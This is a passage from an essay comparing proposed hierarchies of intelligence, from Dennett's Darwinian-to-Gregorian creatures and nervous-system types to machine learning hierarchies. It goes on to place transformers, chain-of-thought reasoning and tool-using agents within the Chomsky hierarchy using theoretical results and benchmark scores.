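- A Darwinian creature inherits its behaviour and can't change it. Animals that happen to like red berries leave fewer young, so after many generations most of the population avoids them, although no individual has learned anything.
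- A Skinnerian creature (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) also learns by trial and error. It eats a berry, falls ill and stops eating them, provided the first berry doesn't kill it.
- A Popperian creature (after the philosopher Karl Popper) can also test an action in its head. It has seen dead birds under the bush, works out what would happen if it ate a berry, and leaves them alone.
- A Gregorian creature (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) can also use tools that others designed, including words. Somebody tells it not to eat the red ones.

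The step from Darwinian to Skinnerian creatures meets the first two conditions well. Suppose red and blue berries are the only food, and each year one colour, chosen at random, is poisonous. If nothing else distinguishes the poisonous berries from the safe ones, any inherited preference will be wrong in about half the years, however elaborate it is. An animal that survives its first mistake and learns from it can eat safely for the rest of the year. The third condition is also easy to meet, because a researcher can change which colour is harmful and see whether the animal changes its behaviour.

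*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) adds a type of creature between these two, called Humean. It learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, but it doesn't learn from the results of its own actions. If a Humean creature pressed a lever by accident and food appeared, it might expect food the next time the lever went down, but this expectation wouldn't lead it to press the lever again. Links between neurons that strengthen when the neurons fire together are enough for Humean learning, whereas Skinnerian learning also needs a way for the results of an action to affect later actions.

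That is a good reason to think the two types of learning differ in kind, and the evidence from animals broadly fits. In the review of invertebrates that Godfrey-Smith uses, many groups show Humean learning, but only some of those also show Skinnerian learning. But it is often hard to tell which type an animal is using. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, avoids bacteria that have made it ill. It may have learned from the result of eating them, or it may have linked their taste with a sick feeling that it already withdraws from.

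### Imagined tests and words

The case for the higher levels of the tower is weaker, because simpler learning may solve a task that seems to require them. A Skinnerian creature can't learn by trial and error to avoid a berry that kills at the first bite, however fast it learns, so avoiding the berry seems to take a Popperian creature. But an animal that was frightened by seeing a companion die from eating one could link the berry with its fright, which takes only Humean learning.

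Godfrey-Smith makes a similar objection to Dennett, who sometimes counts a creature as Popperian if it uses any information to rule out actions before trying them. Even fish meet that standard, but a creature could meet it through Humean learning alone. Godfrey-Smith thinks a real Popperian creature must work out what its actions would lead to. He is confident that people do this, but not that any other animal does.

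An animal with a related ability might see the wind shake fruit from a tree and realise that it could shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested for this ability by giving New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that could be solved in a similar way. The children solved it that way but the crows didn't, although the crows did repeat actions that had earned them food. This is some evidence of a break, but it comes from one kind of puzzle, and an animal that fails it might pass another.

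Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the abilities above the tower's Skinnerian floor form a single sequence, and suggests that they branch instead. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new sizes, but a creature could be good at such abstraction without understanding causes. Learning from others is more widespread than testing actions in the head, so it doesn't have to come later.

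In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) calls the four creatures caricatures and doesn't claim that the floors have sharp edges. He says he wants to keep evolution gradual while marking its plateaus. His example is a rat that avoids a food after a single bout of sickness. The rat seems to have updated a model of the world, but it is easy to trick because it relies on a link with smell. Dennett places it on "something like a continuum" between lessons that are hard to learn and those that are easy. He suggests that some options may also come to "smell" bad before a creature tries them, which would provide a gradual route to Popperian testing but wouldn't rule out a break.

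A warning about berries is a poor test for the Gregorian floor, since an animal could have got the same information in another way. Dennett's cartoon hippopotamus, which keeps thinking it's Tuesday, is a better example. A hippopotamus could never get that thought from watching the swamp, because days of the week exist only where people share a calendar. Dennett believes that language takes people "right off the scale" on which a pig ranks above a lizard. But he says he doesn't know whether a chimpanzee could imagine a man climbing a rope with a dustbin over his head, which only combines familiar things in a new way. If it could, that sort of imagination would not need words.

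### Five types of nervous system

Dennett's floors describe what a creature can do, and several different mechanisms could be responsible. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, instead classify animals by how information moves through their nervous systems. They propose five types:

| Type | Examples | How information flows | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
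| Decentralised | Jellyfish, hydras | Through a net of nerves, with local links between sensing and movement | Quick coordination of a larger body, and simple learning |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | Mainly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining several senses, and learning that depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Around loops, so later stages affect earlier ones | Working memory, selective attention, and linking events separated in time |
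| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Through several looping systems that work in parallel and affect one another | Using the same information in several ways at once, and predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | People | As in laminated brains, but the brain can also represent and change the route | New mental procedures, and efficient use of symbolic language |

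Barron and colleagues think each change probably spread because it saved resources, not because of the abilities it later made possible. For example, a network with loops can reuse the same neurons, whereas a one-way network needs extra layers to do the same work. Once a lineage had loops, its descendants could evolve new uses for them.

One task clearly separates one-way networks from networks with loops. A light flashes repeatedly, and the network must report whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even. A one-way network that keeps nothing from one moment to the next must take in the whole series at once, and because it has a fixed number of inputs, some series will be too long. A loop that switches between two states at each flash can handle a series of any length. Adding inputs or layers to the one-way network raises its limit but never removes it, so the step from one-way networks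 to loops also meets the second condition. A finite automaton with two states can do this task too, so the step lies below the differences between the Chomsky hierarchy's four classes and does not separate any of them.

Real animals don't fit neatly into these levels. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that nematode brains contain some loops, although information flows mainly one way. Nematodes can also learn, so they retain some information over time. A nematode and a fly may therefore differ mostly in degree, by how much of their processing goes through loops.

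There is no comparable argument for a break between recurrent and laminated brains. A large enough network with loops could contain several looping systems, and lamination may just be an efficient way to organise them. According to Barron and colleagues, animals on either side of a line between two kinds of brain may do much the same things, but their descendants are likely to evolve different abilities. This is mainly a claim about lineages, and how likely a lineage is to evolve something is a matter of degree.

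Reflection may be a stronger case. In computing, reflection is a program's ability to read and change its own code. A brain with a similar ability could take on a new procedure without growing new circuits, as a universal Turing machine can. Adding more fixed circuits would not provide this flexibility. But Barron and colleagues note that ordinary computers have reflection too, so it can't be enough for intelligence. It is also unclear what experiment would show that an ape lacks it.

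This ladder is strongest on evidence, because researchers can trace an animal's neural connections as well as watch its behaviour. Behaviour alone could mislead them. For example, sea anemones have no brain but can reportedly learn associations.

Barron and colleagues call the transitions "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that each depends on earlier ones but doesn't make an animal better overall. For example, a nematode can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain. The number of transitions also depends on what one counts. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero" before nervous systems, when unspecialised cells began to coordinate a whole body, as sheets of contracting cells do in placozoans, which are tiny flat animals. He tracks the formation of new tissues and organs, and finds that the last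 three transitions only loosely match that kind of complexity.

### Solving and planning in all systems

The ladders so far concern living things. In *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), the biologist Michael Hochberg extends the idea to physical systems and machines. He holds that intelligence is a property of all systems but takes a small number of distinct forms. He defines a system as an object that uses outside energy to reduce entropy (roughly, disorder), so not every bounded physical object counts.

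His theory has two main parts. Solving is reducing uncertainty at one step towards a goal, such as choosing a single move in chess. Planning is choosing a good sequence of steps. Solving must come first, he argues, because a plan is of little use to a system that can't carry out any of its steps. His main equation, without its subscripts, is

*I* = *U* × (*α* + *β* × *A*)

where:

- *I* is the system's intelligence in pursuing a particular goal;
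- *U* is its solving score, the average share of the available information that it gains at each step, with each step weighted by how much it contributes to the goal;
- *A* is its planning score, the average information available at the steps it chose, divided by the average on the best possible route;
- *α* and *β* are positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger *β* makes planning more important.

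Suppose somebody checks a mushroom's gills and smell to find out whether it is poisonous. They get all the relevant information available from the gills but only half of that available from the smell. If both features contribute fully to the answer, *U* is 0.75. If better features would have offered twice as much information on average, *A* is 0.5. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, *I* is 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.56. If *A* were zero, *I* would be about 0.38.

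Hochberg attributes a "bare-bones" form of intelligence to physical systems because physical laws can reduce uncertainty, though he grants that these systems set no goals, choose no paths and correct no errors. When scattered minerals form a crystal, for example, their arrangement becomes regular, so an observer who knows where a few atoms are can roughly predict where the rest are. In his account, living things can also relate one step to another, animals with more advanced cognition can integrate several steps, and people have general intelligence.

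The equation supports the ubiquity claim less than this suggests. A system that scores zero on planning gets *α* × *U*, so the crystal's intelligence depends on *α*, a weight that Hochberg leaves open. If *α* is close to 0, the crystal has almost no intelligence. *U* measures information that is useful for a goal, and since the crystal has no goal, somebody has to choose one for it. The crystal would score badly if the chosen goal were to keep the minerals scattered.

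The equation doesn't reveal any bands either. *A* measures only how good the route was, so a system that takes the best route by luck scores as well as one that planned it. The case for a break has to rest on the difference between solving and planning. A system that always takes the step that looks best at the moment will get stuck whenever the right route first leads away from the goal, as a river gets stuck in a hollow. Improving its judgement of single steps wouldn't help. But planning can grow gradually, from two steps ahead to three or four, and Hochberg thinks it needs more working memory than solving does. If planning requires only extra memory, it doesn't meet the second condition. Hochberg also says that his categories are not clear-cut.

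Paul Werbos, an early developer of the standard method for training neural networks, had come close to the same combination in a 1999 talk. *What Do Neural Nets and Quantum Theory Tell Us About Mind* contrasts three views of intelligence: as something a system either has or lacks, as a continuous quantity, and as a staircase of levels. Werbos prefers the staircase and thinks we should ask what level a system has reached rather than whether it is intelligent. His steps include reptiles, birds, mammals and symbolic reasoning.

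Werbos places mammals and birds at different levels partly because all mammals have a six-layered neocortex and birds don't. But Barron and colleagues think the corresponding part of a bird's brain probably has an equivalent architecture, with clusters of cells in place of layers. A difference in anatomy is therefore not enough to show that mammals and birds have different levels of intelligence, and Werbos doesn't give a task that separates them.

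*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) distinguishes three levels of intelligence. Immediate intelligence is choosing the best action now, cumulative intelligence adds lifelong learning, and full-spectrum intelligence adds abilities such as language and self-awareness. Each level is an ideal that systems can approximate, so systems may differ only by degree even though the levels have distinct definitions.

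### A learning hierarchy for machines

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis proposed a ladder for AI alone in American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), and later revised it in Communications of the ACM's *An AI Learning Hierarchy*:

| Level | 2019 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Basic automation |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Rule-based systems |
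| 2 | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
| 4 | Interactions among many agents | Generative AI |
| 5 | Creative AI | Reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | Human–machine interaction |
| 7 | – | Aspirational AI |

A supervised system learns from examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled with people's names. An unsupervised system finds groups in data without labels. A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards, such as wins in games against a copy of itself. Generative AI includes language models. Aspirational AI means machines that would think, understand or be conscious.

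In the revised version, one machine is more powerful than another if it can learn, "in a reasonable time", some tasks that the other can't. Denning and Lewis intend this criterion to avoid any definition of intelligence. But they also write that "All the AI machines are Turing complete", meaning that each can compute anything a Turing machine can. If so, a level 1 machine could run a level 5 machine's learning program, given enough time and memory. The levels are therefore not classes of computing power, as Denning and Lewis acknowledge, and no task separates them in the way that aⁿbⁿ separates finite automata from pushdown automata. The claim of Turing completeness also seems too broad, since their example of a level 0 machine is an FM radio, which can't run programs.

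One could instead compare the learning methods, without letting a machine run a program from another level. A system that never changes its rules can't learn from examples, however many rules it has. That would be a difference in kind, like the one between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures. But Denning and Lewis's level 1 examples include a 1952 draughts program that improved itself.

The phrase "in a reasonable time" causes another problem. A machine that needs ten years to learn a task would need less than four days on a computer a thousand times faster. It could then cross the line just by getting more of the same resource, which the second condition rules out.

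Their criterion may also fail to rank the machines. One machine might learn to play Go without examples but be unable to learn people's names from labelled photographs, while another could do the reverse. By that criterion, each would be more powerful than the other. The order is also unsettled, since Denning and Lewis put AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, at level 3 in 2019 and at level 5 in the revised version, above generative AI.

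A reader, A. Louise Perkins, raised other objections in a published exchange, *Hierarchy of Learning* (Perkins, Denning and Lewis, 2020). She pointed out that machines at the lower levels could also use many agents, so using many agents didn't need its own level. She also suggested that an unsupervised system might become creative by learning enough, in which case creative AI would differ only in what it had learned, not in how it learned. She objected that the top two levels describe aims while the others describe methods, and she could find no clear boundary between the levels. Denning and Lewis replied that the levels overlap, and that nobody had built a machine at either of the top two.

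The revised version drops creative AI, but its last level is still an aim. The new level 6 consists of people and machines working together, so a team's success may come more from the people than from any new way for machines to learn.

### The ladders against the four conditions

| Ladder | Does a separating task exist? | Is more of the same not enough? | Can behaviour give evidence? | Do the tasks matter to intelligence? |
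|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four creatures | Yes for learning within a lifetime; less certain for imagined tests and language | Yes for learning within a lifetime; disputed higher up | Partly, because simpler learning can look like a higher floor | Yes |
| Five nervous systems | Yes for adding loops to a one-way network without memory; not shown for lamination | Yes for loops and probably for reflection | Partly, but wiring gives better evidence | Partly, because ordinary computers also have loops and reflection |
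| Solving and planning | Plausible for planning, but not proved | Unclear, because planning may grow with memory | Only if one knows the goal and the best route | Yes for planning; doubtful for forming crystals |
| Learning hierarchy for machines | No, if all the machines are capable of universal computation | No, because a faster machine can learn more in a reasonable time | Partly, because the levels overlap | Yes, if learning is central to intelligence |

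## Where language models fall in the hierarchy

Denning and Lewis ranked language models by how they learn. Language models can also be placed in the Chomsky hierarchy according to which abstract machine they resemble, but the answer depends on whether one examines the network's architecture, the trained network or the deployed system. A network's architecture, or general design, may allow some setting of its adjustable numbers that solves a task for inputs of any length, but training may never produce that setting. A deployed system can do better than the network alone because it can write out intermediate steps or use tools, but it can also make mistakes or run out of space.

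### How a transformer works

Most language models use a network called a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a fixed number of layers and uses the result to predict the next token.

Within a layer, attention lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) compares this to a database search that returns a blend of entries instead of a single one. The network compares each token's query with the key of every available token. The better a key matches, the more its token's value counts in the blend. If all the tokens in the string 1101 match equally well, the blend is the average of the digits, 0.75. A later layer can use this average to determine that the string has more 1s than 0s.

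The network processes all the tokens in a layer at the same time. A longer text therefore requires more comparisons, but each prediction still goes through the same number of layers in sequence.

To produce a longer answer, the model adds each predicted token to the text and runs again. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it makes another pass through its layers for each token, and later passes can use what it has written. Writing therefore lets the model perform more steps in sequence and store their results.

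### Parity in one pass and step by step

The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an even or an odd number of 1s. Like the task with the flashing light, it needs only a finite automaton with two states. For the string 101101, the automaton goes through these states:

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s so far | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd | Even |

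A transformer that writes out the second row needs only the previous entry and the next bit to compute each entry. The thousandth entry takes no more layers than the first, provided the network can still find the right bit.

The transformer can't write down a running result in a single pass. It could use attention to find the proportion of 1s and then work out whether the number of 1s is even. But in a string of 1,000 bits, the right answer changes every time the proportion rises by 0.001. It is easier to determine whether most of the bits are 1s, because that answer changes only once, just above a half.

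In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak nevertheless designed a transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at every length. So the architecture can express a solution, though an awkward one.

### What the architecture can express

Mathematicians have proved that some neural networks are as powerful as Turing machines, but these proofs often assume unlimited time and infinitely precise numbers. Ackerman and Cybenko survey what these networks can do under more realistic limits. A simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a state forward, can then recognise exactly the regular languages. A variant called the LSTM can also count, because it has a memory cell to which it can keep adding 1. The state of a simple recurrent network stays between −1 and 1, so with limited precision it runs out of distinct values. Under the same limits, transformers cannot recognise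 every regular language.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made a more generous assumption about precision, letting the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length *n*. This gives about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million, which is enough to count the tokens. In 2022 they proved that a circuit of threshold gates can do anything such a transformer does in one pass, with a depth that stays fixed and a size that grows at most polynomially with *n*. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1.

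Circuits of this kind can compute parity. They can also check aⁿbⁿcⁿ by comparing three counts, although that language is above the context-free level. But if a widely held conjecture is true, they cannot do every task that a finite automaton can. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and somebody reads out a list of swaps. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can always track where each cup ends up. If the conjecture is true, a one-pass transformer cannot do this for lists of every length, but it can when there are only four cups. This is because the rearrangements of four cups can be broken down into simple cycles like the alternation of odd and even, while the rearrangements of five cannot.

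A one-pass transformer therefore doesn't fit into any single class in the hierarchy. It can do some tasks from higher classes, but probably not all the tasks in the lowest one.

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved how this changes when a transformer writes intermediate steps. They kept the same assumption about precision but, for the larger step counts, slightly changed how the network rescales its values.

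| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can express |
|---|---|
| None | At most what fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only slightly more |
| In proportion to *n* | Every regular language, but nothing above the context-sensitive class |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

So tracking a thousand swaps of the cups takes roughly a thousand written steps. If the transformer could write any number of steps, and had enough precision to keep track of them all, it could simulate any Turing machine.

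Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer can recognise every regular language without writing anything if its number of layers grows with log *n*. For a list of swaps, it can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result remains. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand swaps and 20 for about a million. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would cover any list of swaps a person would ever read out.

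This matters for the condition that adding more of the same resource must not take a system across the line. If the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers handles every length, so the line exists. But each doubling of the length needs only a few more layers, so a large transformer could behave like an automaton for all practical lengths. The theorem alone would then give little reason to expect the transformer to fail.

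### What training finds

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested what networks learn by training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The models used several architectures, including two recurrent networks with added memory, one with a stack and the other with a tape. The training strings were up to 40 symbols long, and the test strings were 41 to 500 symbols long. A network that had only memorised patterns in short strings should fail on the longer ones.

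For each task and architecture, they report the best result from ten random starting points and various settings. The score is the percentage of output symbols the network got right, and they count 90 per cent or more as success. Guessing would score 20 per cent on sorting and 50 per cent on every other task in the table below.

| Task | Class | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
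|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the first and last symbols equal? | Regular | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

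The recurrent networks fit the hierarchy fairly well. The simple ones without added memory succeeded on all four regular tasks and no others. With a stack they could reverse strings, and with a tape they could repeat strings and add numbers. But the networks with a tape failed at binary multiplication and square roots, and no architecture learned to solve equations with an unknown.

The transformers succeeded on only two of the 15 tasks, sorting and comparing the first and last symbols. Sorting is context-sensitive, but a network can do it by counting how often each symbol occurs and ignoring their order. Attention suits this method because it can average over a whole string at once. The transformers did little better than guessing on parity, although it is lower in the hierarchy.

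Delétang and colleagues also inspected some of the trained networks. On parity, the internal states of a simple recurrent network formed four clusters, as they would if it were imitating a small finite automaton. On string reversal, the networks with a stack added each symbol to it until the input ended, then removed them one by one. This suggests more strongly than the scores do that these networks had learned a general rule, although nobody tested them on inputs longer than 500 symbols.

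The transformers' failures are harder to interpret. Because attention ignores order, engineers add numbers to each token to mark its position. Longer strings contain positions that were absent from training. On the reversal task, a transformer's first layer responded to strings of 50 symbols much as it did to strings of 40, but quite differently to strings of 150. The researchers tried four ways of marking position, and also tried leaving it unmarked, but the problem remained. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network shows that some settings work for parity, so the failure on that task was at least partly a failure of training.

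Delétang and colleagues suggest that more data and a larger model are not enough for a transformer to climb the hierarchy. That conclusion applies best to their main set-up, in which the network never received its own output as input. A chain of thought gives a transformer something like the tape that helped the recurrent networks, though the transformer can only add to the tape, not erase it. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) accepts that written steps can serve as memory when the state is easy to put into words. But for each new token, the network still has only a fixed number of sequential operations in which to find the relevant information in a growing text.

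### Tests graded by the hierarchy

Commercial language models are much larger than the networks in that experiment, and many write out long chains of reasoning. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 of them on 115 tasks drawn from all four classes. In one task, the model receives the rules of a linear-bounded automaton that recognises palindromes. It must run the automaton on the string abba and report the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of each type the automaton made. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

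The percentages of correct answers for six of the models were:

| Model | Regular | Context-free, no guessing | Context-free, guessing | Context-sensitive | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 29 | 14 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |

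The context-free tasks are in two columns because some of them need a pushdown automaton that can guess. To recognise a palindrome, for example, it has to guess where the middle is.

Dong and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that performance is "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy, with a sharp drop between context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's performance did drop sharply there, but GPT-5 did better on context-sensitive tasks than on either type of context-free task. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks, which should be the easiest.

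The low scores on regular tasks are a bigger problem for assigning these models to a class. A machine at the context-free level should succeed on regular and context-free tasks and fail above that. These models solved some tasks at every level but failed most of them. That looks more like unreliable execution than a missing type of memory.

Other results from the same study support this reading. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3.1 32 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt was right. Its score on context-sensitive tasks rose from 9 to 44 per cent, and its overall score from 12.5 to 39 per cent. The overall score rose by about five points each time the number of attempts doubled. Dong and colleagues found no hard ceiling, but estimated that reaching 90 per cent would take more than 10,000 attempts per task and a perfect way to identify the right answer.

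A language model also rated the wrong answers, and generally gave higher marks for understanding the terminology than for applying the rules correctly. Language models are not ideal judges of other models' errors, but the ratings fit the pattern in the scores.

Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs got longer, though Dong and colleagues don't state the lengths at which particular models failed. This can happen even if the models aren't missing a capacity. If a model performs each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and a single slip ruins the answer, it will complete 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time but 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. A model with a tenth of the error rate could complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. The two models would differ in degree, even though only one of them could usually finish the longer task.

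### Harder tasks within the lowest class

Some newer tests grade tasks more finely. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks with up to about 64,000 changes of state. A finite automaton can do all of them, but they fall into four nested groups that mathematicians distinguish by their algebra. The examples here are standard ones:

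| Group | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | The automaton never returns to a state it has left | Checking for some a's followed by some b's |
| Aperiodic | It can return to earlier states, but never has to count in cycles | A lamp with separate on and off buttons |
| Soluble | It can count in simple cycles | Parity, or shuffling four cups |
| General finite | Any finite automaton | Shuffling five cups |

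When the researchers trained models directly on these tasks, models with recurrent parts learned rules for the first three groups that also worked on much longer sequences, but had only limited success with the last group. Transformers failed on longer sequences even in the easiest group, and could not learn the hardest group even at the lengths they had trained on.

The commercial models did better. Various Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two groups well. In the other two, their performance fell as the sequences got longer and dropped to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

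This order of difficulty fits the theory of fixed-depth circuits much better than the Chomsky hierarchy, which puts all four groups in one class. But circuit theory doesn't fully explain the results. A one-pass transformer can in principle do everything in the soluble group, and one that writes out enough steps can do all four. The failures must therefore come at least partly from what the models learned in training, or from mistakes and limits on how much they write when they are used.

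Models often fail related tests because they run out of space. *CogniLoad* (2025), a set of puzzles about tracking a series of updates, doesn't grade its tasks by the hierarchy, but it does separate wrong answers from failures caused by running out of space. It reports that at the longest setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded its limit on 268 of 350 puzzles, GPT-5 on 32 of 350, and o3 on 24 of 348. *LEAPS* (2026) describes many models working through every operation one at a time until they reach their limit. A Turing machine with correct rules would fail in the same way if its tape were too short.

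### Agents with memory and tools

Developers often build language models into agents, which are systems that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools such as a search engine or a file store. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses several designs mathematically, starting with a model on its own that can process only a limited amount of text and always gives the same output for the same input. This model is equivalent to a finite automaton because it has only finitely many possible inputs. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and the model has room for a million of them, there are 10 to the power of 5,000,000 ways to fill that space. The same argument classes a laptop as a finite automaton, and one can reply in both cases that a system's mechanism is distinct from the amount of memory it happens to have.

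Many agents split a problem into smaller ones, finish each in turn and return to the larger problem. Viriyasuthee proves that if each problem can have only a limited number of parts, and the agent can't go back to finished work, this design is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, with the unfinished problems as its stack. An agent that can also look up its earlier results can be as powerful as a Turing machine, but only if the look-up system keeps labels for an unlimited history. A search based only on the limited text in view could distinguish only finitely many items.

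Looking up results also saves time. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. An agent that works out the fifth number without notes must work out the third twice, and the repetition grows quickly for later numbers. In the worst case that Viriyasuthee considers, each of *N* calculations depends on all the earlier ones. For 30 calculations, an agent without look-up needs at least 2²⁹ operations, or about 540 million. With look-up, the number grows as *N*² log *N*, or about 4,400 ignoring constant factors. The difference in organisation would therefore matter in practice even where both agents could solve the problem.

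Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, also sort agents by their memory. An agent with a fixed amount of memory is equivalent to a finite automaton, one with only a stack is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, and one that can read and write without limit is equivalent to a Turing machine. They illustrate the classes with three ways to build an agent that books flights. The simplest agent fills in a fixed form with the destination, date and budget. The second keeps a stack of tasks, so it can pause the booking to check a calendar and then return. The most powerful can save any number of notes and reread them in any order.

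The two papers disagree about ReAct, a popular design in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and using tools. Viriyasuthee treats it as a pushdown automaton. In one version of their paper, Koohestani and colleagues put it at the level of a Turing machine because it has a scratchpad it can read and write. In a fuller version, they call it equivalent to a finite automaton if the scratchpad has a fixed size and to a Turing machine if it has no limit. ReAct thus appears in three classes depending on what one assumes about its memory, so the name of a design, or of the model inside it, is not enough to place a system in the hierarchy.

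An agent's class affects what engineers can check about its behavior. If a booking agent has finitely many states, they can check whether it could ever reach the payment step without the customer's confirmation, or how likely that is. No general method can answer such questions for all agents with unlimited memory, for the same reason that none can determine whether every Turing machine will halt. Engineers can make checking possible again by limiting how long an agent runs or how much it stores, but the agent then loses the extra computing power that unlimited memory provides.

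We can also infer little from that power about the language model inside the agent. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that agents built from several transformers, simple tools and a memory can do whatever a Turing machine can. But a Turing machine's controller is only a short table of rules, and the machine reaches the top class mainly because its tape is unlimited. Koohestani and colleagues similarly point out that any number of finite agents together are equivalent to one large finite automaton, but become equivalent to a Turing machine if they share an unlimited memory.

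Tools make it harder still to say which part of a system is responsible for its success. Dong and colleagues report that ordinary programs solved their tasks perfectly in less than a thousandth of a second, while the models took seconds or minutes and usually failed. An agent that can run code could write a short program for parity and get the right answer for a string of a million bits. The model would have to recognise the task and write a correct program, but the program would keep track of the bits.

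## How each view judges AI systems

A model that writes a program to count bits, instead of counting them itself, is intelligent by some definitions and not by others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how far apart the definitions are:

| What intelligence is | Verdict on Astra | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated computation (Wolfram in 2002) | On a level with a person, and with the weather | Signs that its behaviour is not obviously simple |
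| Reaching goals by varied means (Levin) | Some | Experiments that put obstacles in its way or compare ways of controlling it |
| Success in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Some | Scores on a wide range of tasks, however it gets them |
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Some, but the amount depends on what it already knew | The practice it needs for an unfamiliar task |
| Anticipation that serves the system's own survival (Sims, writing about cognition) | None | Behaviour that keeps the whole system going |
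| A place in the Chomsky hierarchy | Depends on its memory and tools | Longer inputs, extra memory and inspection of its mechanism |
| Doing more with less (Krakauer and colleagues) | Unproven | Compact concepts inside the network that it reuses for new problems |

Some of these disagreements are mostly about words. Levin and Sims could agree about everything Astra does, and Sims could still deny that it has cognition because answering questions doesn't help Astra survive. Other disagreements depend on facts that researchers could discover, such as how much practice Astra needs or whether it has compact concepts.

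### What researchers believe

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked researchers what they mean by intelligence and whether language models have it. They collected 303 complete responses through social media and mailing lists between November 2024 and January 2025. Another 86 people left the survey unfinished, and many of them stopped just after the background questions. Most respondents were academics, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America. Their fields included language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy.

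The respondents picked the criteria that matter to their own use of the word "intelligence", and then the criteria that they thought current language models lacked. The results for six of the criteria were:

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
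| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

Twenty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 40 per cent thought that future systems using similar technology would be. Senior researchers were the most sceptical group. About 77 per cent of them disagreed that current systems are intelligent, whereas 56 per cent of students agreed. The 16 per cent of respondents who were trying to create intelligent technology were also more likely to agree.

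Højer and colleagues also gave the respondents a list of living things and machines and asked which were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose adult humans. Chatbots based on language models ranked between ants and amoebas, above chess programs, self-driving cars and older chatbots. Respondents chose agents based on language models slightly less often than the chatbots. This is odd if intelligence is what a system can do, because developers make an agent by giving a model more ways to act.

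This order shows how many people thought each entity met their own minimum for intelligence, not how intelligent they thought it was. The list also had no river or thermostat, so it provides little evidence about the ubiquity claim.

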